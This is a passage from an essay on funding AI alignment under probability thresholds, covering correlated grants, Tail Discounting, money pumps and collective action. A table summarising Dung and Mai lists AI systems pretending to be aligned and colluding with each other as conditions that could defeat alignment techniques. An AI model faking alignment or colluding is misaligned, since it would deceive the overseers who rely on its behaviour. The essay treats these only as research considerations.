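The part in brackets can't be greater than 1, so P can't be greater than q, however many projects there are.

If 200 independent projects each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If the projects instead all depend on a condition with a probability of 0.1%, each has a 1 in 10 chance when the condition holds. At least one is then practically certain to succeed, so the combined chance is 0.1%. Fifty projects would already give 0.0995%. A funder with a threshold of 1% should count the independent programme and ignore the other, even though each project has the same odds in both.

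Kosonen gives an extreme example in which a googolplex of people all face Pascal's mugger. The mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so even if everyone pays, the chance that at least one person receives the promised happy days is still tiny. In the formula, p and q are equal, and P stays at p for every n.

If eight billion people each paid a different mugger at the odds in Bostrom's dialogue, one in 10 quadrillion, their combined chance would be about 1 in 1.25 million, provided the muggers' powers were independent. That passes the foundation's threshold, which seems to be a problem for anyone who tests combined chances. But it is hard to see how the muggers could be independent, because they all need magic to be possible. Someone who gives that a probability below one in 10 million can ignore all eight billion muggers.

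A shared condition does much less damage when it is more probable than the threshold. The number of bets needed is then about

n ≈ (q ÷ p) × −ln(1 − t/q)

| Probability of the shared condition | Bets needed, compared with independent bets |
|---|---|
| 100 times t | 1.005 times as many |
| 10 times t | 1.05 times as many |
| Twice t | 1.4 times as many |
| 1.1 times t | 2.6 times as many |
| t or less | No number is enough |

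Correlation between projects mostly doesn't matter to funders with very low probability thresholds. If every alignment project depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being true, nobody can get an even chance of success by funding more projects. But the shared assumption makes almost no difference to a funder whose threshold is one in 10 million.

### What alignment projects have in common

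All alignment grants depend on the same condition, that the catastrophe would otherwise happen. If that risk is 0.1%, 690 million grants would therefore give the foundation at most a 0.1% chance of averting the catastrophe, rather than an even chance.

Other conditions are plausible too. The projects may all need enough time before dangerous systems arrive. They may all need AI developers to adopt outside research, and they may all assume that future systems will resemble the ones researchers can study now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a 1-in-2 chance of enough time and a 1-in-20 chance that developers adopt any of this work, and that these are independent of each other. Then

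q = 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1 in 40,000

The foundation's combined chance falls by only 2%, from 1 in 1 million to about 1 in 1.02 million. Someone with Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 would need about 17% more grants than before. But someone with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 should ignore the entire effort, no matter how much money goes into it. At a 5% risk the limit rises to 1 in 800, so enough grants could again reach Buffon's threshold.

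Doubts about an approach can also act as a shared condition. A reviewer might think there is a 90% chance that a whole agenda rests on a mistake. If she applies this doubt to each project separately, she will cut each one's chance of success by a factor of ten. When she combines those chances, she also needs to remember that the mistake would make all the projects fail together.

There is little evidence about how closely the success of different agendas is connected. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no earlier study of this. They start from "defence in depth", which means using several protections so that if one fails, others can still work. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail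 together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

They then compare seven alignment techniques. Three fit easily into the way companies already train models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, letting another AI system do the rating, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. Another is debate, where two systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker systems, whose combined work then trains a better one. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Dung and Mai ask which of these could fail under each of seven conditions:

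| Condition | Techniques at risk, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Systems generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear |
| Systems start pretending to be aligned early in development | 4 |
| Training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour in many others | 4 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
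| AI systems collude with each other | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | 2, and 1 unclear |

The three techniques that fit current training share almost all their weaknesses, so fifty grants to improve them may be closer to one bet than to fifty. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both.

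This is some reason to expect substantial correlation, but it doesn't give a value for q. Dung and Mai assign no probabilities to the conditions, and their definition requires only that a technique have a non-negligible chance of failing when a condition holds, so two techniques can share a weakness without failing together. The counts are also uncertain. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory, and their text suggests that iterated amplification is open to deception and collusion, while their summary table indicates that it is open to neither. They leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, where many alignment funders spend part of their money. And they ask whether finished techniques would work, whereas a funder also has to consider whether the research will produce them.

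Even without good estimates, a funder can gain a lot by spreading money across projects that depend on different conditions. In the earlier example, 200 projects with a 1-in-10,000 chance each had a combined chance of 0.1% because they all depended on one condition. If the funder divides them into four groups of fifty, each with its own independent condition of the same probability, the combined chance rises to 0.4%. With ten groups of twenty, it is almost 0.9%. Open Philanthropy's list of 21 research areas might protect it in this way, but only to the extent that the areas depend on different conditions.

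### When one success is enough

Correlation between the 200 projects does not change their expected number of successes, which is 0.02. If the projects are independent, that expected value comes almost entirely from a chance of about 2% that a single project succeeds. If they all depend on the condition that has a 0.1% chance of holding, then 999 times in 1,000 none of them succeed, and once in 1,000 about twenty do.

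If the projects aimed to cure twenty different diseases, twenty successes at once could be twenty times as good as one, and the correlation would not reduce expected value. But alignment projects often aim to prevent the same catastrophe. If any one success would be enough to prevent it, the other nineteen would add nothing.

The extra chance that one more project contributes, when n similar projects are already under way, is

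p(1 − p/q)ⁿ

For a 201st independent project, this is about 1 in 10,200, barely less than its chance on its own. For a 201st project that depends on the shared condition, it is about 1 in 14 trillion. A project with a tenth of the chance that depends on a different condition would be a far better choice. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques with uncorrelated weaknesses, even over techniques that are less likely to fail.

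A second success can still be useful as a backup. If one technique prevents the catastrophe 90% of the time, a second with the same reliability and independent failures raises that to 99%. A third adds only 0.9 percentage points. If the techniques always fail together, the second adds nothing.

Redundancy also complicates the difference-making probability of a single grant. Suppose two projects are both certain to succeed and either would be enough. Each has a difference-making probability of zero against a baseline that includes the other, but the pair has a probability of one against a baseline that includes neither. Adding the two zeros would undervalue the pair, while adding the probabilities that each project would have on its own would count the same benefit twice. A funder avoids both errors by estimating the probability for the whole portfolio against a baseline in which it funds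 none of the projects.

### What a bundle is worth

Baseline Tail Discounting removes probability t from each end of the range of differences an option makes, so it can be used to calculate an exact value for a bundle of this kind. Kosonen defines the rule but doesn't apply it to bundles, and the figures that follow are original calculations. The example is a bundle of a hundred independent projects, each with a 0.1% chance of averting a catastrophe, and the threshold t is 1%. Averting the catastrophe is worth 1, successes after the first add nothing, and costs are ignored.

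On its own, each project's chance of success fits inside the slice that the rule removes, so the project is worth 0. A hundred separate assessments therefore add up to 0. For the bundle,

P = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

and its value is

(P − t) ÷ (1 − 2t) = (0.095 − 0.01) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.087

An expected-value maximiser would put it at 0.095, so the bundle keeps about nine-tenths of its value.

| Projects in the bundle | Undiscounted value | Value under Baseline Tail Discounting |
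|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.635 |

The figure in the bottom row is slightly higher with discounting than without, because the rule ignores some of the probability of failure as well as some of the probability of success. Ignoring failures has the larger effect once success is more likely than failure. If the chance of success reached 99%, the rule would treat success as certain.

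If every success counted in full, as it might if each project dealt with a different catastrophe, the discounted value of a hundred projects would still be 0.087. The chance of two or more successes is only about 0.5%, so all those cases fall within the 1% slice that the rule ignores. The undiscounted value would rise to 0.1, so the rule would remove more of it.

Correlation makes a much bigger difference. If all hundred projects depend on a condition with a probability of 2%, their combined chance is just under 2%, and the rule halves the value of the bundle, from 0.020 to 0.010. If the condition has a probability of 0.5%, the bundle is worth nothing under the rule, even if it contains a million such projects.

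### One more grant, and the mugger again

Suppose the foundation has made ninety grants at one in a billion each, which puts it just below its threshold. Oddly, the ninety-first grant counts for nothing, because the total will still be too small. For the same reason, the foundation shouldn't care whether its money buys a 1-in-100-million or a 1-in-20-million chance. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) raises this objection to discounting in general, arguing that people who ignore improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

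Under State Discounting with the three-column table, roughly the hundredth grant adds the expected benefit of all hundred at once, which is 800 lives. It therefore seems to save lives at $125 each, although it is no better than the earlier grants, which seemed worthless. Under Baseline Tail Discounting, the benefit of the first hundred grants is never counted, but each later grant counts almost in full. After a thousand grants, another at the same odds is worth eight expected lives for $100,000, as it would be to an expected-value maximiser. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even "timid" theories, which refuse to be reckless about tiny probabilities, tend to recommend some long shots, and this is one way that can happen.

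Judging grants as a package could let a bad one through. Suppose someone adds a $100,000 project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success to the foundation's thousand grants. If the board only asks whether the whole package passes, the project gets through, because the package was already well above the threshold. But if the board compares the package with and without the project, it will see that the project costs $12.5 million per expected life, a thousand times as much as the others. Anyone who approves spending in bulk can make this mistake, with or without a threshold.

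The officer who tests every grant separately is less able to catch the bad one, because she gives the good grants no value either. She can tell them apart only by comparing whole portfolios against the same baseline, in which the foundation spends nothing. If she takes the existing thousand grants as the baseline, every further grant falls below the threshold again. The treasurer who wanted to cancel awards one at a time also took the existing grants as the baseline, so the loss from each cancellation fell below the threshold too.

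The mugger who wanted $10 from the foundation could outbid every other applicant once the board let him promise as many lives as he liked, but he can't under Baseline Tail Discounting. His prize is the greatest possible gain, so it goes into the discounted slice at the top. Its probability takes up a little of that slice, so an equally small part of the ordinary gains is pushed out and still counts. The effect is exactly as if he had promised only to avert the AI catastrophe, so he is still far too expensive, and promising more lives won't make the grant better value for money.

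The mugger gains something by joining a portfolio that passes, because his chance now counts, whereas on its own it would be treated as zero. But the rule limits his prize to what the other projects offer, and his odds are very poor for a prize of that size. It would take about a billion other independent muggers with the same odds before their large promises began to outgrow the slice.

### The long-run argument

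People who maximise expected value often defend long shots by arguing that such bets pay off in the long run. Satan's biased coin was an invented case where they don't, but there are also problems with applying the argument to more ordinary long shots.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives an example where the argument looks strong. A disease has infected 1,000 people in a city. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is sure to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But if officials face the same choice in a hundred independent outbreaks, always taking the risky response saves 50,000 people on average, while always taking the safe one saves 40,000. The chance that the risky policy does no better is 2.8%.

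A hundred rounds are enough here because each bet succeeds half the time. Suppose instead that the risky option has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people, and the safe option is sure to save four. The risky option again has the higher expected value, eight lives against four. But after a hundred rounds there is only a 1-in-10-million chance that it has done better, and after a million rounds only a 1-in-1,000 chance. That chance doesn't pass 50% until about 690 million rounds, by which time the safe policy would have saved nearly 2.8 billion people. Over any number of rounds that a funder will actually face, the safe policy will almost certainly turn out better, despite its lower expected value.

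A person who uses a threshold will switch much sooner. With t at one in 10 million, Baseline Tail Discounting favours the risky policy once there are more than about 200 rounds, when that policy's chance of doing better is still only about 1 in 5 million (another original calculation). She switches because the combined chance has become large enough to count, even though she may still be almost certain that the safe policy will save more people.

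Zhao thinks the simple long-run argument is incomplete even for the disease. Many choices never come up again, and the argument still needs a reason why a policy for a hundred outbreaks should settle what to do in one. The risky policy is also never certain to turn out better. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so telling her that a bad outcome is unlikely may not persuade her.

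Zhao's version of the argument uses a long series of different decisions, either over one person's life or among many people, instead of repetitions of the same bet. He argues that everyone except the most extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer a series in which people always choose the option with the highest expected value. If single choices should follow the series we prefer, we should choose that option each time. But the number of decisions needed to produce this preference still depends on how small the probabilities are, and a series long enough for coin tosses may be much too short for chances of one in a billion.

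Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused a 50–50 bet to win $200 or lose $100 but would take a hundred of them. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, his preferences are inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

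Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory can make sense of refusing the single bet but accepting a hundred. In one version, a person multiplies the difference between the worse and better outcomes by the square of the better one's probability, then adds the result to the worse outcome. The single bet is then worth −$100 + 0.25 × $300 = −$25, while the hundred bets are worth about $4,005. This version has no threshold, but combining small chances still increases their total weight. Squaring gives the foundation's one-in-a-billion grant a weight of 1 in a quintillion (10¹⁸) and its whole programme a weight of 1 in a trillion, a thousand times the total for the separate grants.

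Thoma thinks people should try to choose as they would if they had all their future risky choices in view, which makes it hard to justify refusing each bet as though it were the only one. This supports the board's view of the grants over the officer's. But Samuelson's bets are independent in two ways. Winning one doesn't make the colleague more likely to win the next, and it doesn't reduce what the next win is worth to him, assuming he values every dollar equally. Alignment grants may lack the first kind of independence because of their shared conditions, and they certainly lack the second if one success is enough.

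Wilkinson's version of the long-run argument considers the small decisions of countless people rather than those of a single funder. If they all maximise expected value, he suggests, even fanatical choices will eventually produce good results. Kosonen adds that this is true only if the chances are independent enough. The successes must also be able to add up across many occasions. A world with millions of unrelated dangers might meet both conditions, but a thousand grants aimed at one AI catastrophe do not, because they all bear on a single outcome that can be averted only once, and that none of them may be able to avert.

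The argument also assumes that the series of bets continues. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, a blog post, uses "gambler's ruin" to show that maximising expected utility doesn't always make people likely to do best over time. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin flip that either triples her money or loses it all. Each bet raises her expected wealth by half, so after ten bets her expected wealth is about £58. But she has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of having any money left, and once she loses it she can't bet again. Funders trying to prevent human extinction are in a similar position, because if they fail there will be no later rounds to make up the loss.

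## One funder's grants over time

The foundation has so far decided on its whole programme at once. Most funders spread their decisions over years, and a committee that meets in January knows what it has already spent but can only guess what it will spend later. If its members use a threshold, they have to decide how much past and future spending to include.

### Judging similar choices together

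Monton and Nicholas Smith think a person should judge her relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability of some event across those choices is above the threshold, she should not ignore that event in any of them. Kosonen explains that they were answering the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who had raised a problem for people who ignore small probabilities when making decisions over time.

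Seat belts show the appeal of the idea. The danger on a single car trip is tiny, as with Lewis's careless road crossings, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. The essay suggests that someone who wears a seat belt on a 500-mile drive may be following a general commitment that reduces her lifetime risk, rather than calculating the risk of that drive.

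The driver's choices are similar because she takes the same precaution against the same danger every time. A foundation's grants vary much more, but they could be similar in at least three ways.

A funder could group its grants by agenda. A foundation that spends $4 million on the inner workings of neural networks one year and $4 million on tests for dangerous capabilities the next would have two separate totals. But a total shouldn't return to zero just because researchers rename their work.

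Grouping grants by probability works even less well. A grant with a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a catastrophe and a grant with a one-in-2-billion chance of averting the same catastrophe clearly count toward the same total. A grant with a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a particular shipwreck does not, even though its odds match the first grant's.

Grouping by catastrophe fits the proposal best, because Monton and Smith want to add up the chances of a single event. The board still has some freedom in how it describes that event. A woman who doesn't care whether she dies in a car or on a bicycle should presumably count her seat belt and her helmet together. Likewise, a foundation that wants to prevent human extinction should count its pandemic and alignment grants together, while one that cares specifically about AI should not. Two boards with identical grants could therefore get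 different totals because they state their goals differently.

### A three-year plan and its renewals

Suppose the foundation begins with a smaller programme of forty $100,000 grants a year for three years, costing $12 million in total. Each grant still has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, the chances can be added together, and the threshold is still one in 10 million.

| Decision at the start of | Chance from that year's grants | Chance from that year and later years | Chance from all three years |
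|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 8.3 million |
| Year 2 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 8.3 million |
| Year 3 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 8.3 million |

The three-year programme passes the threshold as a whole, although no single year does. A board that assesses all the remaining years together will approve the plan in the first year and cancel it in the second, when the remaining two years have only a 1-in-12.5-million chance of success. It will have spent $4 million on a chance it would have refused to fund on its own. If the board foresees this, it won't start the programme.

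At the conservative rate, a three-year plan has this problem when annual spending is between about $3.3 million and $10 million. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the range is $67,000 to $200,000. A foundation that spends more than the top of the range passes the threshold every year, but only if it decides on a whole year's grants at once.

A committee that awards grants one at a time, looks only at the future and cannot commit itself in advance will fund nothing, even from the full programme of a thousand grants, much as the treasurer's one-by-one cancellations would eliminate them all. Before it funds anything, the committee can foresee that it will decline the last grant. The 999th grant must therefore also pass by itself, and it fails. The same reasoning applies to each earlier grant, back to the first.

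Kosonen points out that Monton and Smith assume rational people can commit themselves to later choices. This assumption matters here because a committee that can commit itself can choose the whole programme at the first meeting. Otherwise, the committee can still identify the best plan by judging the choices together, but it may abandon that plan later.

### Whether past grants count

The committee could also avoid the unravelling by counting the grants it has already made. The last grant would then complete a set of a thousand grants that together have a one-in-a-million chance of success, so it would pass the threshold.

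Stefánsson notes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that when a rule gives different answers for single chemicals and for the whole set, a risk manager needs to recall all her past decisions and foresee her future ones. Risk regulators have good reason to count past decisions, because people may still be exposed to chemicals approved years ago, so a new chemical adds to an existing danger.

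If the first forty projects the board funded have finished and found nothing useful, they no longer have any chance of averting the catastrophe, so the board should not count them. If they are still running, they may yet succeed, but cancelling the second year won't affect their chances. People usually accept that money already spent is no reason to spend more, and the same seems true of chances that earlier grants have already created.

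Counting past grants would also favor funders with long histories. After its first hundred grants, the foundation would be permanently above its threshold, so it could take into account any later grant addressing the same catastrophe, however unlikely that grant was to succeed. A new foundation with the same threshold would have to ignore an identical application, even though the project would be just as good.

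Losing a quarter of the budget can end the programme even if the board counts past grants along with future ones. Suppose the foundation has spent $6 million after eighteen months when a fall in the stock market halves the remaining $6 million. The programme now consists of ninety grants instead of 120, and its total chance of about 1 in 11 million is below the board's threshold. By its own rule, the board should therefore cancel the last thirty grants. An expected-value maximiser would still value each of those grants at eight lives, the same as before the cut.

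The board could have allowed for a possible cut when it approved the plan. With a 50% chance of losing the $3 million, the programme had about a 1-in-9.5-million chance of averting the catastrophe, just enough to pass. But after the cut, the chance is 1 in 11 million, so the board has to either make an exception to its threshold or drop a plan that it was right to approve under that threshold.

### The Independence axiom

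All these reversals happen because the chance of success depends on when the board does the calculation. Expected-value maximisers avoid them partly because they satisfy Independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. Write X ≻ Y for "X is better than Y", and XpZ for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axiom is:

If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

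If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a lottery ticket that may win you X to one that may win you Y, as long as the tickets have the same odds and the same consolation prize. Someone with a threshold can violate this because making X part of a larger gamble may push the probability of its good outcome below the threshold.

For example, suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that a supporter will leave the foundation $50 million. If the money arrives, the board can spend it on clinics that are certain to save 1,000 lives, or on alignment research with a 1-in-2-million chance of averting the catastrophe. That chance is above the threshold, and under Baseline Tail Discounting it is worth about 3,200 lives, so the board would choose alignment. But before anyone knows whether the money will come, the alignment plan has only a 1-in-20-million chance of averting the catastrophe, which the board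 ignores. The clinic plan is then worth about 100 lives, so the board prefers it.

Now the supporter's lawyer offers, for a $10,000 fee, to amend the will so that the bequest must go to the clinics. The board pays because it knows it would otherwise spend the bequest on alignment, which it currently considers worthless. Yet it could have avoided the fee and still had the clinics by leaving the will alone and building them when the money came.

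### The money pump

Paying for something you could have kept for free is the mark of a money pump. The version that Kosonen finds most troubling involves a possible loss. It uses the two packages that she used against Tail Discounting, but now the owner reaches them in stages. The threshold is 1%, and there are three prospects:

- A pays nothing.
- B is a fair coin toss that pays $1 on heads and loses $1,000,000 on tails.
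- C pays $1 for certain.

A trader who uses Tail Discounting prefers A to B, as almost anyone would. She starts with a gamble that gives her B if an event e happens, which has a 2% probability, and C otherwise. An exploiter first offers to exchange this gamble for one that pays half a cent less in every case. If she refuses and e happens, he will offer her A in place of B. If she accepts, he will make no second offer.

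She works backwards from the second offer. If it comes, she will take A, since nothing is better than an even chance of losing a million dollars. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with A if e happens and C otherwise. The table compares her three possible plans:

| Plan | e and tails (1%) | e and heads (1%) | No e (98%) | Value under Tail Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
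| Refuse the first, accept the second | $0 | $0 | $1 | about $0.99 |
| Accept the first | −$1,000,000.005 | $0.995 | $0.995 | $0.995 |

In the first and third plans, the slice at the bottom contains the whole 1% chance of losing a million dollars, so she ignores it. She knows she won't follow the first plan, because she would take A when the time came. That leaves a choice between $0.99 and $0.995, and she accepts the first offer. She has paid half a cent to give up her only chance to avoid the million-dollar coin toss, and her plan is worse in every state than refusing both offers.

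Baseline Tail Discounting protects her if she treats the gamble she already holds as the baseline. But if she has nothing and someone offers her the gamble, she will again end up with the version that pays half a cent less.

### What a committee could do about it

One way to avoid this pump is to choose myopically, taking whatever looks best now without considering what you will do later. A myopic trader refuses the first offer, because her current gamble looks half a cent better, and then accepts A if e happens. But Kosonen shows that she can be exploited if the arrangement is reversed. In the foundation's case, suppose the will already reserves the $50 million for alignment. A myopic board pays $10,000 to change this to clinics and, when the money arrives, accepts an offer to change it back. It ends up with the original arrangement and $10,000 less.

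A myopic committee can also approve projects that it should reject by its own threshold. Kosonen describes a series of bets, with a threshold just below 1%. The first offers a 1% chance of $10 and otherwise loses a cent. Anyone who wins is offered a second bet, with a 1% chance of $10,000 and a loss of $10 otherwise. Anyone who wins that is offered a third, with a 1% chance of $10 million and a loss of $10,000 otherwise. Each bet looks good by itself, but someone who accepts every bet offered has a 99% chance of losing a cent and only a one-in-a-million chance of the final prize. A committee could make the same mistake with a project funded in four stages, each with a 1-in-100 chance of leading to the next or, at the end, of averting the catastrophe. If the committee counted success at each stage as valuable in itself, it would approve every stage, although the project's overall chance of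 success was 1 in 100 million.

Resolute choice is more promising. A resolute person sticks to her plan unless something unexpected happens. A resolute board would finish its three-year programme, and it would leave the will alone and build the clinics. Foundations can make themselves more resolute by signing multi-year grant agreements, which are harder to cancel than informal plans. They would still need to decide whether a budget cut is unexpected enough to release them.

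Kosonen accepts that someone might reasonably keep to a plan like the one for the clinics, where both options are good. She objects that resoluteness also commits people to terrible choices. The trader would have to refuse A and go through with the million-dollar coin toss even after learning that e had happened. The loss could be as large as you like, and by then its probability could be close to 1.

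For a grantmaking committee, the equivalent might be a rule that saves everyone a little time by letting grantees publish their results without review. Suppose there is a 1-in-5-million chance that a grantee will discover something that would have a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe if published. When the committee adopts the rule, the chance of this catastrophe is about 1 in 10.2 million, so under Baseline Tail Discounting the committee ignores it. It even prefers this rule to one with an exception for such a discovery, because the exception would very slightly reduce the chance of saving time. If a grantee then reports the discovery, a resolute committee lets her publish, because it already considered this possibility when it adopted the rule.

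A defender of resolute choice could reply that following a good plan sometimes requires a choice that would be unreasonable by itself. Kosonen thinks this choice is too unreasonable for that defence to work. She adds that people who ignore small probabilities have the same problem even if they aren't resolute, because they would lock in their later decision at the start if they could, giving up the chance to use free information. The committee, for example, would waive its right to stop a publication. She concedes that some people may find this argument circular, because calling the lock-in irrational may just be another way of calling the original preference irrational.

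Self-regulation, which Kosonen adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, means avoiding any choice that could lead you, if you followed your preferences, to a plan you would not have chosen from the full list. It gives the board no guidance about the will. From the full list, the board would choose to build the clinics without paying the lawyer, but paying leads to clinics at an unnecessary cost of $10,000, and refusing leads to the alignment programme. Similarly, the board would choose all three years of the three-year programme from the full list, but it can only fund one year and then stop, or fund nothing.

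A narrower policy is never to pay for a plan you could keep for free. The board would then turn the lawyer down and spend any bequest on alignment. Kosonen shows that someone with this policy may still pay twice as much as necessary for a plan they don't already have. Refusing every plan that is available at a lower price fixes that, but Kosonen finds the result arbitrary. The board would refuse to waste $10,000 on the clinics, yet accept an alignment plan that it considers even worse at the time. The policy is also easy to get around. If the lawyer's version of the will made the bequest slightly less likely, it would no longer be the same plan at a higher price, and the board could pay for it.

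### How serious the problem is

Kosonen concludes that the Independence Money Pump "greatly undermines the plausibility" of ignoring small probabilities. She is less worried by another pump, which exploits the jump in value at the threshold. In that pump, a person pays a fixed sum to raise a chance from just below the threshold to just above it. The increase can be arbitrarily small, but the person still gets something for the money, whereas the trader who pays half a cent gets nothing.

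The trader could object that refusing both offers was never really open to her, because she would always have accepted the second. Kosonen replies that this misses the purpose of a money pump, which is to test a set of preferences. Someone with different preferences could have kept the original gamble for free.

That seems right as a criticism of the theory, but a foundation is unlikely to meet anyone who has designed a series of trades to exploit its threshold. It is much more likely to abandon a programme after a year or pay for a restriction it doesn't need, and its board can make both mistakes while following the threshold correctly.

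Giving up the threshold does not remove every money pump. Kosonen notes that people who maximise expected utility without an upper limit on value can also be exploited, because they violate versions of Independence that apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. A grantmaking committee can probably accept that risk, since it will never have to assess such a gamble, whereas it may have to renew a three-year programme every January.

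## Many funders working on one problem

A board can try to commit itself to next year's grants, but it cannot commit other foundations. Twenty small foundations may therefore each ignore a chance that they would count if they merged. Kosonen addresses this problem in the last chapter of her thesis, which asks whether people who ignore small probabilities can justifiably ignore the long-term future too. She thinks they cannot, and her reason depends on what many donors can do together.

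### The No Difference Argument

Shivani's $10,000 is very unlikely to determine whether an existential catastrophe happens, so perhaps she should act as if it had no chance of doing so. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. State Discounting expresses it most directly because it removes the middle column of Shivani's table, the only one in which her gift prevents a catastrophe. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about this work, Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument the strongest of the three she considers. The other two are that existential catastrophes are too improbable to count, and that the future is too small to matter once we set aside unlikely scenarios such as space settlement.

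The argument is a bigger problem for some causes than for others. On Kosonen's figures, Shivani's chance is 1 in 10 billion if she gives to AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion if she gives to pandemic prevention, and 1 in 33 quadrillion if she gives to asteroid detection. Even Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would exclude asteroid detection. People who have billions to give, or who work on the problem themselves, may have a much better chance than Shivani, so the argument doesn't apply to everyone.

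### A preventable collision

Kosonen tests this reasoning with a case called Asteroid, in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, which she says is unrealistic. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Each attempt has a small cost.

Suppose there are 60 million systems with different operators, and each has an independent 1-in-20-million chance of stopping the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. But an operator who ignores chances below 1 in 10 million looks at the chance that her own launch makes the difference. If nobody else fires, that chance is 1 in 20 million. If everybody else fires, it is about 1 in 400 million, because another system will probably stop the asteroid anyway. Both chances are below her threshold, so she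 doesn't fire and saves the cost of a launch. The other operators do the same, so the asteroid hits.

An operator who maximised expected value would fire if the launch was cheap, because it would save about 20 of the world's eight billion people in expectation even if everyone else fired too.

Kosonen calls this an Each-We Dilemma, a term she takes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In such a dilemma, each person does what is best by a theory's standard, yet together they do worse by that standard. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people do badly as a group because each looks after her own interests, but the operators here are impartial, want the same result and accept the same theory.

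Other versions of discounting have a similar problem. Kosonen tests rules that ignore improbable outcomes by imagining many asteroids, each unlikely to hit and each with its own defence system. At least one asteroid will probably hit if nobody acts, but every operator who follows such a rule ignores the asteroid she could stop. Kosonen says the argument also works, with suitable changes, against Baseline Tail Discounting.

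Ordinary Tail Discounting does a little better. Suppose the original asteroid is certain to hit if nobody fires. If an operator expects the others to do nothing, survival is improbable enough, even if she fires, to fall within the slice of best outcomes she ignores, so she does nothing too. But if she expects at least two others to fire, her own launch counts. Sixty million people using this rule could all fire or all do nothing, depending on what they expected of each other.

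### Voting and nuclear reactors

Elections raise the same question, since a single vote hardly ever decides one. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, replied to two essays which claimed that act utilitarians, who try to maximise expected utility, should ignore very tiny chances. He used an estimate that one vote in an American presidential election has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected value of voting for the better candidate is

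(average benefit per American × 200 million ÷ 100 million) − cost of voting

The vote is worth casting if that candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half the value of the time it takes to vote. If that time is worth $20, the average benefit has to be more than $10. But a person with a threshold of one in 10 million treats her chance of deciding the election as zero and stays at home, however much better her candidate is. If everyone on her side does this and the other side votes, her candidate loses.

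A vote is a hundred times more likely to make a difference than Shivani's gift. She would have to give $1 million, at the conservative rate, to have the same chance. Voters as a group are also certain to decide the election, whereas alignment funders may be unable to avert the catastrophe whatever they do.

Parfit also discusses nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored these chances could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

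He concludes that people should not ignore a small chance when they will take it very many times. A defender of thresholds can agree if she applies the threshold to the combined chance. But he also says that when the stakes are very high, people should not ignore any chance, however small, and this would require Pascal to take the mugger's offer seriously. The engineers' policy is alarming because it makes a catastrophe almost certain, so the reactor example supports only the point about repetition.

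In his letter, Parfit adds that even a tiny chance is still a chance. That is true, but people who use a threshold can agree. They claim only that they may leave such a chance out of a decision.

### Two ways to take other people into account

Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities can avoid Each-We Dilemmas only by accepting Collective Difference-Making. Under this rule, an agent considers other people's choices and asks whether all of them together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen gives two readings of the rule.

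One response is that everyone should choose a threshold low enough to prevent these dilemmas, and lower it again if they still arise. A threshold of 1 in a billion would be low enough for Asteroid, but if the same work is divided among more people, the threshold has to fall further. At the conservative rate, a one-cent gift to alignment has a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of averting the catastrophe, and a hundred billion such gifts add up to $1 billion. A threshold low enough to count each gift would also count the promise made by Bostrom's mugger, since Pascal gave it the same probability.

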